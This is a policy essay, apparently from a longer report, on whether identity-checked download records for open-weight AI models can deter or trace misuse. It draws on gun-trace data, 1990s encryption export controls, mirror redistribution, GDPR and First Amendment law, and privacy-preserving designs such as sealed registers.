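Here r is the probability that the person is in the record, i that the recorded identity is true, t that investigators trace the act to that entry, and p that a penalty follows. Each probability after r is conditional on the earlier events. The table compares someone planning a fraud with a recipient considering posting the file publicly. The figures are invented for illustration.

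| Probability | Fraud with the model | Posting a marked file |
|---|---|---|
| Person is in the record | 50% | 100% |
| Identity is true | 90% | 90% |
| Investigators trace the act | 5% | 80% |
| A penalty follows | 30% | 30% |
| All four | 0.7% | 22% |

The fraudster's chance of a penalty is about 1 in 150. If the fraud would bring in €10,000 and the penalty would be as bad as losing €200,000, the expected loss is about €1,350, so the record alone wouldn't make the fraud unprofitable on average. The recipient who posts the file has an expected loss of about €43,000 and probably earns nothing from posting it.

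A perfect identity check would raise the fraudster's chance of a penalty only from 0.68% to 0.75%, while doubling the chance of a successful trace would raise it to 1.35%. Even a 5% chance of a successful trace seems high, because the South Korean authorities identified only 11% of the attackers by any method, and a trace through a model's weights works only if every link described above holds.

The fraudster also has some control over the first factor. Someone planning a crime can look for a copy whose downloads aren't recorded, and if they apply for access, they have more reason than most to use a false name. But people respond to the risk they perceive, which may be much higher than the real one. A student with a career ahead may find even a 1% chance of prosecution frightening.

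### Evidence from gun sales

The United States has long kept purchase records for guns. When police recover a gun, they can send its serial number to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The bureau asks the manufacturer which wholesaler or shop received the gun, then traces the sales to the shop that sold it to the public. The shop's paperwork identifies the first buyer. The serial number works like a per-recipient mark, and the shop must check the buyer's identity document, so this system is stricter than most gates on model weights.

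In a 2016 survey, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics asked prisoners who had carried a gun during their offence where they got it. Only 7% had bought it under their own name from a licensed dealer. Another 43% got it on the street or from the underground market, and 25% from family or friends or as a gift. If we replace the first two factors in the fraud calculation with 7%, the chance of a penalty falls from about 1 in 150 to about 1 in 1,000.

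The survey doesn't prove that gun records fail to deter. Some of these prisoners may have avoided shops because of the records, and background checks would have stopped others from buying there. The survey would also have missed people whom the records deterred from crime altogether, since they wouldn't be in prison. But the prisoners did get guns, even though their suppliers had to give them up, whereas someone who passes on a model's weights keeps their own copy.

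An experiment in Los Angeles in 2007 and 2008 gives more direct evidence of how buyers respond. The criminologist Greg Ridgeway and colleagues sent a letter to randomly chosen new gun buyers in two neighbourhoods. It reminded them that police could trace the gun to them if someone used it in a crime, and that they had to record any sale. These buyers later reported guns stolen at more than twice the rate of buyers who didn't get the letter. Some may have reported thefts they would otherwise have ignored, while others may have been covering up illegal sales. Either way, they apparently believed that the record could lead to them. Similarly, a recipient of model weights who knows the download is recorded might report a break-in promptly, which could help an investigator even if the report prevented no crime.

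### Leads, warnings and refusals

Supporters can reply that a download record can help identify a culprit when combined with other evidence. Investigators often have a description of a suspect already, and checking it against a list of downloaders is easier than finding someone from the list alone. Suppose 200 people fit the description of an attacker, and 2% of such people have downloaded the model. If the attacker downloaded it too and gave a real name, the record narrows the 200 to about five, the attacker and four others. If the attacker got a copy elsewhere, the same search leaves the police with four innocent people.

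If the developer learns that thieves are stealing copies from company servers, it can also warn every recipient and tell them what to look for. This benefit is modest but dependable. It requires only a working email address, so it doesn't justify asking for a passport.

The record also lets a developer refuse later models to someone who has misused or leaked an earlier one. Refusal could hurt a company that depends on regular upgrades, and the developer can act on weaker evidence than a court would need. The developer of ARTEX had no such record. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that he ended public releases and support for everyone, including security staff who used the program to test their own systems. With a record of verified users, he could have refused only the suspicious ones.

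Neither approach affects copies that people already have. The Straits Times published its report on 9 October. From 17 October, CrowdStrike saw Vapor Panda's ARTEX server attacking organisations in at least 14 countries.

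## Mirrors, redistribution and copies outside the record

A developer's download record leaves out anyone who gets the file from another recipient, however strictly the developer checks passports, because that transfer doesn't go through the developer's servers. What an investigator can still learn about these people depends on how they got the copy.

### Four kinds of copy

Some licences allow anyone to redistribute the weights. The gated *Apertus 1.5* uses one of these, Apache 2.0, as does LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese language models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that restrictions on use can burden responsible users, while people who intend misuse may ignore them. Someone who downloads a model under this licence and posts it on their company's website has done nothing wrong. A per-recipient mark in a misused copy could still identify that person, but they had no duty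 to ask who was downloading it, so the trace would stop with them and not reach whoever misused the model.

Some people fine-tune the model, or convert it to lower precision so that it runs on a laptop, and upload the result without requiring downloaders to identify themselves. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), anyone who redistributes Meta's Llama 4 must include the licence and an attribution notice, display "Built with Llama", and begin the name of any derived model with "Llama". These labels show later users where the model came from, but they don't give Meta a record of who those users are.

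A file may go this way from the developer to someone who modifies it, then to someone who converts it, and then to the user. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed safety training, and 8,164 converted copies, or about 2.4 for each modified model. Only 24% of the accounts that modified models also redistributed them in converted form. If a mark survived all these steps, it would identify the person who modified the model, who may know nothing about the user.

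If the terms forbid redistribution, the developer can ask the host to remove a re-uploaded copy. The host has an account for the uploader and may have logs of who downloaded the copy. An investigator with a court order might obtain those logs, but nobody has verified the names in them, and the host may be in a country that ignores the order.

Peer-to-peer copies, such as the torrent through which LLaMA leaked, have no central host to keep a log. People sharing a file over BitTorrent can see some of one another's network addresses, so an observer may collect a partial list while the sharing goes on. That list won't include anyone who copied the file from a friend's hard drive.

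### The missing 60%

Suppose 10,000 people each use one copy of a gated model, and 60% of the copies come from mirrors. The developer's record then includes at most 4,000 of these users, and the developer can identify fewer if some of them gave false names.

Suppose also that 10 of the 10,000 plan serious harm. If they got their copies the same way as everyone else, four would be in the record. But they have more reason than most to avoid being recorded, so assume nine of them use a mirror.

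| | In the record | Outside the record |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Users planning harm | 1 | 9 |
| Proportion planning harm | 1 in 4,000 | About 1 in 670 |

The record covers 40% of users but only 10% of those planning harm, so a user outside it is six times as likely to be planning harm as one inside it. In the earlier deterrence calculation, lowering the fraudster's chance of being in the record from 50% to 10% cuts the chance of a penalty from about 1 in 150 to 1 in 740.

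The 60% is an assumption. No published study appears to have measured how downloads of a gated model divide between the official files and ungated copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) has the closest data. It analysed Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Among models created in the final year, the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models.

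A repackaged version of Llama 3.2 was also among the ten most downloaded models of that year, while none of Meta's own uploads was. Meta often gates its models. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), a medical study that used 22 open-weight models, lists Llama 3.1 and 3.3 among those whose licence users must accept, several of which also required an access request. Some people who used the repackaged Llama therefore probably never applied to Meta. But the 16.4% includes copies of models that never had a gate, so it can't replace the assumed 60%.

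Even a complete count of downloads from the hub wouldn't give the number of users. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that people also get models from other platforms, such as ModelScope, and that a company can download a model once and run it on all its own machines. Automated software tests raise the count without adding users, because they download the same model repeatedly.

### The encryption downloads of the 1990s

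American institutions ran gated downloads for a similar purpose thirty years ago. US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and sending it to any country except Canada required a licence. FindLaw's *United States Export Controls And The Internet* says the State Department informally expected anyone who put such software online to control access to it. The server had to refuse connections from abroad, or issue a temporary password after the operator verified that the request came from the United States or Canada. Users also had to read and accept a statement about export law.

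MIT distributed PGP, Phil Zimmermann's program for encrypting messages, only to US citizens in the United States and Canadian citizens in Canada. According to Jeffrey Schiller's *Why can't I get PGP from MIT* (1996), users had to answer questions about export law and licensing, and their computer's internet name had to end in .edu, .com, .mil, .gov, .us or .ca. Schiller, who ran the site in his spare time, added exceptions by hand and received about 20 requests a day for them. The name check turned away Americans whose provider used .net, but it would have let in a foreigner whose company had a .com name.

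For example, *Encryption Software Access*, the download form for the communications program Kermit, asked whether the user and the computer were both in the United States or Canada "right now", and whether the user was a US citizen, a US permanent resident or a Canadian citizen. It also warned that the rules covered software "already easily available outside of North America".

Netscape came closer to keeping a download record. In July 1996, it began offering Americans a version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption keys, while the export version had 40-bit keys. An attacker trying every key would have 2⁸⁸ times as many to try with the 128-bit version. Users entered their name, address, email address and telephone number in a download form. Netscape engineer Jeff Weinstein (1996) explained in *Netscape download requirements* that the company had agreed to archive the answers in case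 law enforcement needed them. A notice near the submit button warned that "ALL SUBMISSIONS ARE LOGGED" and that false answers broke export law.

The server checked some of these details against one another and rejected one applicant who had entered a Cleveland address with a New York area code. The check caught a typing mistake, but anyone could have passed it by copying a matching name, address and number from a telephone directory. Netscape's director of security, Jeff Treuhaft, said that the company had written approval for the screening but didn't claim that it was "guaranteed or perfect", according to the trade newsletter *Weekly Dispatches from the Internet Front* (1996). The newsletter added that a determined foreigner could buy the same software on disk in an American shop.

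Copies were abroad within the month. Lucky Green (1996), replying to a message of 18 July in *“Address verification databases”?*, wrote that the American version was already on file servers in other countries. Green didn't say when the copies had arrived, and they may have come from shop disks rather than the gated download. Netscape tried to remove stray copies. Tom Paquin (1996), in *US versions of Netscape now available*, said that the company reported known distribution errors to the State Department and that everyone involved had cooperated in cleaning them up. Removal works only if the company knows where the copy is and the host is willing to delete it.

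The Commerce Department took over most of these controls in December. Its rule in the Federal Register (1996) required distributors to check that the requesting computer was in the United States, notify the user of the export controls, and obtain an acknowledgment, unless the department had approved other precautions. The rule's standard checks didn't include the user's name. The department exempted encryption code printed in a book but still controlled the same code on a disk.

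By then, foreign users also had the option of an add-on that Scott Weisman (1996), a developer in Jerusalem, announced in November 1996. It was built on a free Australian encryption library. According to the announcement, which Dave Farber (1996) forwarded to a mailing list, the add-on gave international Netscape users the same strong encryption as North Americans. In June 1997, about eleven months after the gated download began, Netscape (1997) received permission to export its own 128-bit browser for use with certified services.

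A much weaker check is still in force for certain encryption products. *Export of encryption source code and object code software*, from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, calls for checking that the downloader's address doesn't belong to a foreign government. Publicly available source code is exempt once the publisher meets some conditions.

Castro (2024), in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, concludes that limiting lawful distribution did not keep encryption from bad actors, and expects the same with AI models. This conclusion may understate how much the limits affected everyone else. Microsoft (1996) offered the 40-bit version of its browser worldwide, but required an online affidavit and a check of the user's location for the 128-bit version. Many people abroad probably used the 40-bit version without looking for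 a better one. It is unclear whether any investigator ever used Netscape's archive, but it would have held mostly the names of Americans entitled to the software.

### Where the comparison breaks down

One escaped copy of a browser was enough to supply the world, and the same is true of a model. A browser was only a few megabytes, whereas a model with a trillion parameters is about two terabytes at the usual precision. But at 220 megabytes per second, the speed at which one person downloaded LLaMA in 2023, downloading two terabytes still takes only about two and a half hours. The exemption for books would be less useful for models, since even one with 8 billion parameters would fill more than 2.5 million pages at 3,000 numbers per page.

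Hardware makes a bigger difference, because an ordinary home computer could run the browser, but the largest models need data-centre chips, which most people have to rent. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and that this affects how well takedown requests work. Someone who gets a large model from a mirror may therefore still have to use a cloud company that knows who is paying. A small model, or a large one compressed enough, can run at home.

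Models also become outdated faster than encryption software. A program that properly used a 128-bit key kept its value for decades, because guessing such a key is still impractical. A model can fall behind newer ones within months, so a gate that delayed mirrors for half a year might cover much of the period when people most wanted that model. The delay would help less against a specific harm the model makes possible, because an old model can do as much harm as it could on the day it leaked.

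### Removing copies and slowing their spread

A hub can calculate the hash of every uploaded file and block any file whose hash is on a list of restricted ones. This check is fast and almost never flags the wrong file. If each of 10,000 recipients has a differently marked copy, the list needs 10,000 hashes per file, which a computer can still search quickly. But the check misses converted and fine-tuned copies because their hashes differ from the original's. To find those, the hub would need slower, less certain tests that compare models' weights or outputs.

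Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, found that hubs hesitate to act against a model with any potentially beneficial use and generally prefer to make access harder rather than remove the model. The threat of removal can also lead users to make more copies. Gorwa and Veale quote a user of Civitai, a hub for image models, who spent an hour saving models of celebrities for fear that the site was about to take them down.

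Redistribution is concentrated enough for removals to have some effect. Three accounts made 52% of the converted copies that 10a Labs found. One of them, responsible for 11%, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. But removing every copy is much harder than removing most of them. If a model has ten copies and the hub has a 90% chance of finding each one, there is about a 65% chance that at least one survives.

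A surviving copy matters less if few people use it. In the example with 10,000 users, suppose half of the 6,000 mirror users can't find a copy after the removals and go through the gate instead. The record then covers 70% of users, up from 40%. But if all nine of the mirror users who plan harm find another copy, the record still covers only one in ten of the people it was meant to trace.

Copies available elsewhere limit how far friction can stop casual misusers, but a person who might misuse a model on impulse may still give up when the obvious link requires a passport. GitHub told NTIA that even publicly posted material is obscure by default, and that its spread depends on platforms helping people find it. However, asking for personal details creates little friction if nobody checks the answers. Gorwa and Veale suggest that collecting unverified contact details could amount to "friction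 theatre".

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) defends a stronger measure, a ban on open-weight models that fail safety assessments. He argues that US law can reach hubs such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, and that driving dangerous models underground would make them unattractive to ordinary companies and users. He accepts that offshore facilities are a problem and proposes cooperation with China. A ban gives a law-abiding company a reason to avoid every copy, but if the only barrier is an identity check, the company may see an ungated copy on a well-known hub as a way to save time.

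Developers can also keep the weights within a small vetted group. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance per month of leaking the file or having it stolen, independently of the others. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak in six months is about 26%. With 5,000, it is over 99% in the first month. The risk is lower with small groups and short periods, which would suit a developer that wants a few months of testing before a wider release. A small group doesn't guarantee secrecy, since Mistral's model leaked through one of only a few early customers.

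### Passing the check on

A licence could allow redistribution but require anyone who shares the model to repeat the identity check and keep a record. Existing licences pass on simpler duties. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative to give recipients a copy of the agreement.

Redistributors often lose track of even these duties. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that derived models tend to have more permissive licences than their originals. Some models whose licences forbade commercial use had derivatives under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The original terms may still be legally binding, but a user who reads only the new licence won't know that there was supposed to be a check.

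A longer chain of redistributors also makes a gap more likely. To follow a copy from the developer to its user, an investigator needs a record from every redistributor in between. If each has an 80% chance of keeping one, a chain of three has complete records only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The investigator would also have to persuade all three to cooperate. One of them may be a student who converts models as a hobby and has no secure way to store copies of passports.

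The hub could take over much of this work by applying the original model's gate to every model whose uploader declares it a derivative. Alternatively, a developer who fine-tunes a model could publish only the changes, so that users have to get the original through its own gate. Either arrangement would keep downloaders' names in one place. Honest uploaders would probably accept either one if the hub made it easy, but someone who wanted to avoid the record could upload a complete model under another name.

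### Models from countries without a gate

Even if developers could prevent every mirror, users might choose a different model. Of the models listed in the medical study, Qwen3 and Mistral-7B were ungated, so anyone unwilling to request access to Llama could have used one of those. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that when the United States makes its models harder to get, it merely sends users elsewhere. Its example is the Chinese model GLM 5.2. Within weeks of its release, security researchers found it about as good as leading American models on tests of finding software vulnerabilities. Among the recent models that Longpre and colleagues examined, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%.

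The US government rejected a similar argument about encryption. President Clinton's 1996 order, quoted in the Federal Register, stated that exports might harm national security even where comparable foreign products were available, and that the facts about those products were too sensitive to disclose. Export controls may still slow down people who don't switch to a foreign product. The argument is stronger against download records, because a criminal who chooses an ungated foreign model leaves no entry.

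The substitution argument is weaker when the gated model has a longer lead over ungated ones. If a model can do something dangerous that no ungated model can, people who want that ability have to pass the gate or find a mirror. Suppose the developer prevents mirrors for six months, but a comparable ungated model appears after two. The people the record is meant to trace can then avoid it after two months by using the other model. If the gated model has no lead, they can avoid the record from the first day.

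Foreign models may not stay ungated. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Washington was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, and more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Such measures could lengthen a gated model's lead by making its rivals harder to get, but existing copies of those rivals would remain in use.

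## Privacy costs and the burden on researchers

In the mirror example, 3,999 of the 4,000 people in the developer's record planned no harm, yet they bear almost all the burden of identification. They hand over personal data that someone may later steal or demand, and some wait weeks for a model or never get it.

### What a register of downloaders reveals

Several entries together can reveal a plan, even if each one reveals little. Marta's entry shows only that a software company wanted a language model. But if six employees of a drug company request three protein models and a toxicity model in the same week, a competitor could guess what they are working on. A professor's downloads may reveal the subject of a paper a year before it appears.

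The developer who receives these requests often works in the same field as the applicants, and the hub sees requests for every developer's models. According to *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face. Nvidia also releases its own models, so it owns a company that can see who downloads its competitors' models.

In his essay, Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident planning a protest. She can't risk using a hosted model, because the company can read her questions and a government can ask the company for them, so she downloads the weights and works in private. A download record would reveal much less than a host's logs because it wouldn't contain her plans. But it would contain her name, and to download the weights she might have to show a passport issued by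 the government she is protesting against.

Gladstein concedes that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need, so for now the privacy of running a model locally mostly helps people with a powerful computer.

### Demands for the names

American booksellers have already faced demands for their customers' names. In 2006, a federal grand jury investigating a man who had sold about 24,000 used books through Amazon demanded the company's records on him, including the identities of thousands of buyers. The government later reduced the request to 120 buyers, whom it wanted only as witnesses. Amazon handed over most of the records but refused to name any buyers.

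In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *In re Grand Jury Subpoena to Amazon.com Dated August 7, 2006* (2007), Judge Stephen Crocker held that the buyers had a First Amendment right that he had to weigh against the investigation. He told Amazon to write to some of them itself. Those who replied could speak to investigators, and the government would never learn the names of the rest. Prosecutors then withdrew the subpoena, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can the First Amendment Defeat A Grand Jury Subpoena?*

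When North Carolina's tax authority demanded more than 50 million Amazon purchase records, a federal judge again protected the buyers, according to the ACLU of Northern California. In Colorado, police wanted to know who had bought two books on making illegal drugs. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the bookshop, Tattered Cover, didn't have to tell them because they had not shown the required compelling interest in the information, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported.

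Recipients of weights can't count on the same outcome. Amazon and Tattered Cover both went to court for their customers, but a small laboratory might just give the police its download records. The rulings also depend on books being a form of expression. Crocker remarked that the case would have been different if the man had sold pottery or bricks. If courts decide that weights are machine parts rather than expression, download records may get no more protection than a brick seller's sales records.

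Foreign recipients may also worry about American access to their data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 made it easier for American courts, in serious criminal investigations, to get data stored abroad. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that the law caused a backlash in France. French AI experts later warned their president that the American plan to identify cloud customers endangered privacy and trade secrets. A register of downloaders would contain less about a company's work than the reports under that plan, which were to include details of training runs, but it could cover far more people.

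### A theft of identity documents

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support agents to copy customer records. According to Geudens, in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, they took images of government identity documents, contact details, partial Social Security numbers, account balances and transaction histories. They got no passwords. The theft affected almost 70,000 people, fewer than 1% of the exchange's monthly active customers.

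The thieves wanted a list of customers they could contact while pretending to be Coinbase. They also demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked into sending money.

Encryption couldn't have prevented this, because the agents needed to read the records to do their jobs. A developer that handles appeals over rejected passports also needs staff who can look at the passports. Unlike a stolen access token, which takes a minute to replace, a recipient's face and date of birth can't be replaced.

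### What European data-protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to developers outside the EU if they offer their models to people inside it. An American developer that checks the passport of someone in Portugal therefore has to comply.

The developer first needs a lawful basis, one of six permitted reasons for using personal data. Consent is a weak choice, because people must give it freely and Marta can't have the model without it. Legal obligation works only if EU law or a member state's law requires the register, so an American statute wouldn't be enough. That probably leaves "legitimate interests", for which the developer must show that it has a real purpose, that it needs the data for this purpose, and that Marta's interests don't outweigh its own. This is easier to show for a model that could help someone build a weapon than for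 one that summarises emails.

Matching a selfie to a passport usually involves biometric data, for which the GDPR sets stricter conditions. Developers would normally need Marta's explicit consent, and for that consent to be freely given, they might have to offer another way of proving her identity, such as a video call.

Data minimisation means collecting only what the purpose requires. A useful download record has seven fields, and a passport image is not one of them. The developer could check the passport, record the name and the date of the check, and delete the image the same day. But if Marta later claimed that an impostor had applied in her name, the image would no longer be available as evidence.

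The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, which conflicts with tracing leaks. A leak may surface years after the download, and a developer that has deleted the names by then cannot look up who received the weights. Banks in the EU and the United States must generally keep identity records for five years after the customer relationship ends, as Geudens notes. No similar rule sets a retention period for developers of open-weight models. The end of the relationship is also hard to define for them, since a recipient may run her copy for ten years without contacting the developer again.

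Suppose half of all leaks surface within a year of the download, and half of the remainder surface in each later year. A developer that deletes names after one year can still look them up for 50% of leaks. This rises to 75% after two years, 88% after three, and 97% after five. The fifth year adds only about 3 percentage points, but the names are as easy to steal in that year as in the first. This pattern is hypothetical, but LLaMA leaked within about a week, and demand for most models falls as better ones appear, so keeping names for two or three years seems easier to defend than keeping them for ten. However, fraud or a cyberattack using an old model could come to light much later than a leak.

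Recipients can ask a developer to erase their data. The developer may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim. That argument is strong once a marked copy has leaked, but before any leak the developer can argue only that it might someday have a claim against someone.

Sending the record abroad needs its own justification. The EU allows transfers to countries whose data protection it considers adequate, and otherwise usually requires contractual safeguards. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. Allison and Triolo expected the cloud identity rules to give privacy campaigners another argument against such transfers. A developer could avoid part of the problem by storing European users' names in Europe, but an American investigator might then have to go through a European court to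 see them.

### The free-speech dispute over weights

The First Amendment restricts the government, so a law requiring companies to gate their models could violate it, but a company that chooses to gate its own model doesn't. The First Amendment argument about publishing weights goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. He sued after the State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or a paper describing the algorithm.

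People write and read programs as source code, which software converts into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The district court considered both to be protected language. It compared object code to a player piano roll, which is still music even though it directs the instrument rather than a musician. An appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the State Department settled before the court issued a new opinion. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts this history and stresses that the panel's opinion has no legal force, although other courts often cite it.

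Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment*, use a piano roll analogy to argue that weights, like object code, communicate information to a computer, and that instructions such as recipes are speech even when they are purely functional. On this view, anyone who wants to publish weights would have a protected interest in doing so. However, they quote the district court, and the appeals panel explicitly left the question of object code open.

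Rozenshtein thinks model weights don't count as speech, because people seldom use them to communicate and even an expert can't read a list of billions of numbers. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain how a padlock works is to hand someone the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech, including robbing a bank to show how it is done.

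Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights, because a training process produces them. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that developers still make editorial decisions when they select training data and set a model's guardrails, and that the Supreme Court protected such decisions for social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice*. This is a better argument than the piano roll argument because it doesn't need anyone to read the weights. But it may protect developers' choices without protecting every way of distributing the weights.

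Even if model weights count as speech, courts could still uphold limits on distributing them. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. Courts often allow such a restriction if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than necessary.

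### Bans, registers and anonymous readers

A ban on publishing stops the developer from releasing the weights to the public, whereas a duty to identify recipients lets the developer release them to anyone who gives a name. The main burden therefore shifts to people who want to receive the model anonymously. Rozenshtein's argument concerns a right to distribute weights, and someone who accepts it could still object to download records on behalf of recipients.

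Their best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had ordered the Post Office to hold back foreign mail that it considered communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card within 20 days asking for it. The Court struck the law down. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* calls it the first decision to protect listeners independently of any right of the speaker. The card resembles an access form because both require people to put their names to a request for something others may disapprove of. But the card went straight to the government, whereas a developer would normally hold the form.

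A more recent case favours supporters of identity checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes certain sexually explicit websites verify visitors' ages. Howe (2025) reports in *Court allows Texas’ law on age-verification for pornography sites* that the majority called proof of age a "modest burden", while Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law should have faced the strictest test. The digital-rights group EFF says the ruling damages anonymity but applies only to certain sexual material. The Texas law also forbids companies that check ages from keeping the identifying information, whereas a download record is meant to preserve it, so supporters of such records can't simply apply the Court's reasoning to them.

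Both precedents concern people who want to read or watch something. A recipient of weights gets a tool that produces text, and lawyers disagree about whether that text is speech. Barthold says Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reply that a model has no intentions, so its output isn't speech and users can't claim a right to receive it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a middle position, expecting courts to protect the text people produce with a model, as those people's own amplified speech, but not to protect the weights.

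Rozenshtein concedes that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game. He doubts this matters for most users, because they can use hosted models. Gladstein's dissidents can't use hosted models safely, so they would probably have the strongest claim, at least if they were in the United States.

A duty to identify recipients can also work like a ban on small publishers. A student who has improved a model can post it on a website today. If the law required passport checks, the student would have to pay for them or find a hub willing to run them, and couldn't use BitTorrent. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing system for releasing models if it had proper procedures. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether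 weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Limiting the duty to a few especially dangerous models would make it easier to defend, since the government would have to justify fewer checks and could point to a specific harm.

### Keeping names out of the developer's hands

Developers can reduce the privacy risks by having an outside verifier check the documents and keep them. The verifier tells the developer only that applicant 8841 has passed. If Marta wants models from 30 developers, one company has her passport instead of 30 companies. That company becomes a much more attractive target for thieves. The Coinbase thieves succeeded by bribing support staff, and a verifier would need support staff too. Tracing also depends on a second party, as it does when a record is split between two systems, and it fails if the verifier has gone out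 of business.

A sealed register goes further: the developer encrypts each name with a separate key and splits that key among several custodians, who cooperate only on a court's order. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a key. Suppose the key to Marta's entry is 7. The developer picks a random slope, 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The first custodian gets the height of the line at x = 1, which is 10. The second gets 13 and the third 16.

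If the first and third custodians cooperate, they can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. Going back one step from the first custodian's 10 gives them the key, 7. A single custodian knows only one point, and a line through that point could lead to any key. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, which guarantees that one share reveals nothing about the key.

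The seal works well with per-recipient marks, because the developer can ask a court to open only the entry that matches the leaked copy. Without marks, the court might have to expose 300 people to find the leaker, and a judge who followed the Colorado bookshop ruling might refuse. The seal slows tracing in either case. The developer also can't check whether a new applicant leaked an earlier model unless the custodians help. The developer can keep email addresses outside the seal to warn everyone about thefts, although many addresses contain a name.

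Crocker's letters to book buyers suggest a less intrusive way to use a register. Without giving investigators any names, the holder could ask recipients who had noticed a break-in to come forward. This might produce witnesses, but the leaker would be unlikely to reply.

Some credentials let an applicant prove one fact, such as working at a university, without giving a name. The cryptographer David Chaum described one of the techniques behind them, the blind signature, in the 1980s. In an example with small numbers, the university publishes 3 and 33 and keeps 7 secret, and each result is the remainder after dividing by 33.

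1. Aisha picks a serial number, 31, and a random disguise, 2. She calculates 31 × 2³ = 248, which leaves 17, and sends the 17 to her university.
2. The university checks that she works there. It signs the 17 by raising it to the secret power of 7, which leaves 8, and returns the 8.
3. Aisha divides the 8 by her disguise and gets 4, the signature for her serial number.
4. She gives 31 and 4 to the developer, who calculates 4³ = 64. This leaves 31, so the signature is valid.

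The university knows that it signed something for Aisha, but it never saw the 31 or the 4. The developer knows that one of the university's researchers has applied, but not which one. This would be enough for an access check like AlphaFold 3's if Google only wanted to keep companies out.

A developer that wants accountability has to let somebody connect each copy of the weights to a person. An anonymous credential would prevent this, so nobody could trace a leaked copy marked with serial number 31, and a dishonest researcher could sell the credential with little risk. Designers can add an encrypted name that custodians open on a court's order, but this creates a sealed register again and requires the same trust in the custodians.

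### Delays, refusals and repeated experiments

NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists harm to research among the main drawbacks of restrictions. It warns that they could slow work on bias, security and how models function internally, and could push talent to more permissive countries. It adds that the harm depends on the type of restriction. Requiring approval for access is far milder than a ban if requests are decided within two days. Most of the evidence on approval requirements concerns delays and refusals rather than abandoned projects.

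Google and PhysioNet usually answer applications within two weeks, but in 2022 PhysioNet warned of 45-day delays, which would take up half of a 90-day internship. A three-year project could accommodate a delay that long if the researchers applied early, but they don't always know in advance which model they will need.

Refusals are harder to measure. The applicant from Harbin who asked Meta why it had rejected them, and the developer whose OpenAI check failed without explanation, show that refusals happen but not how often, because people who get the model have no reason to post about it. A refusal rate published by one large developer would be much better evidence of how common they are than more complaints would be.

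Some rules exclude people regardless of the quality of their applications. PhysioNet's restrictions on users in China and five other countries apply even to researchers with excellent references. Requiring an institutional email excludes retired scientists and independent researchers. Wybitul warns that requiring professional certificates would similarly exclude people in countries that don't issue them, and suggests that developers work with regional authorities and review affected applicants by hand in the meantime. Some of those excluded will look for a mirror instead, which makes the download record less complete.

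Gating also makes experiments harder to repeat. Suppose a study like the medical one with 22 open-weight models uses six gated models, and each developer independently approves 95% of honest applicants. A second team then has only about a 74% chance of getting all six (0.95⁶). If the terms forbid redistribution, the first team can't share its copies. A team missing one model can still repeat most of the work, but if its results differ, it may not know whether the missing model is the reason.

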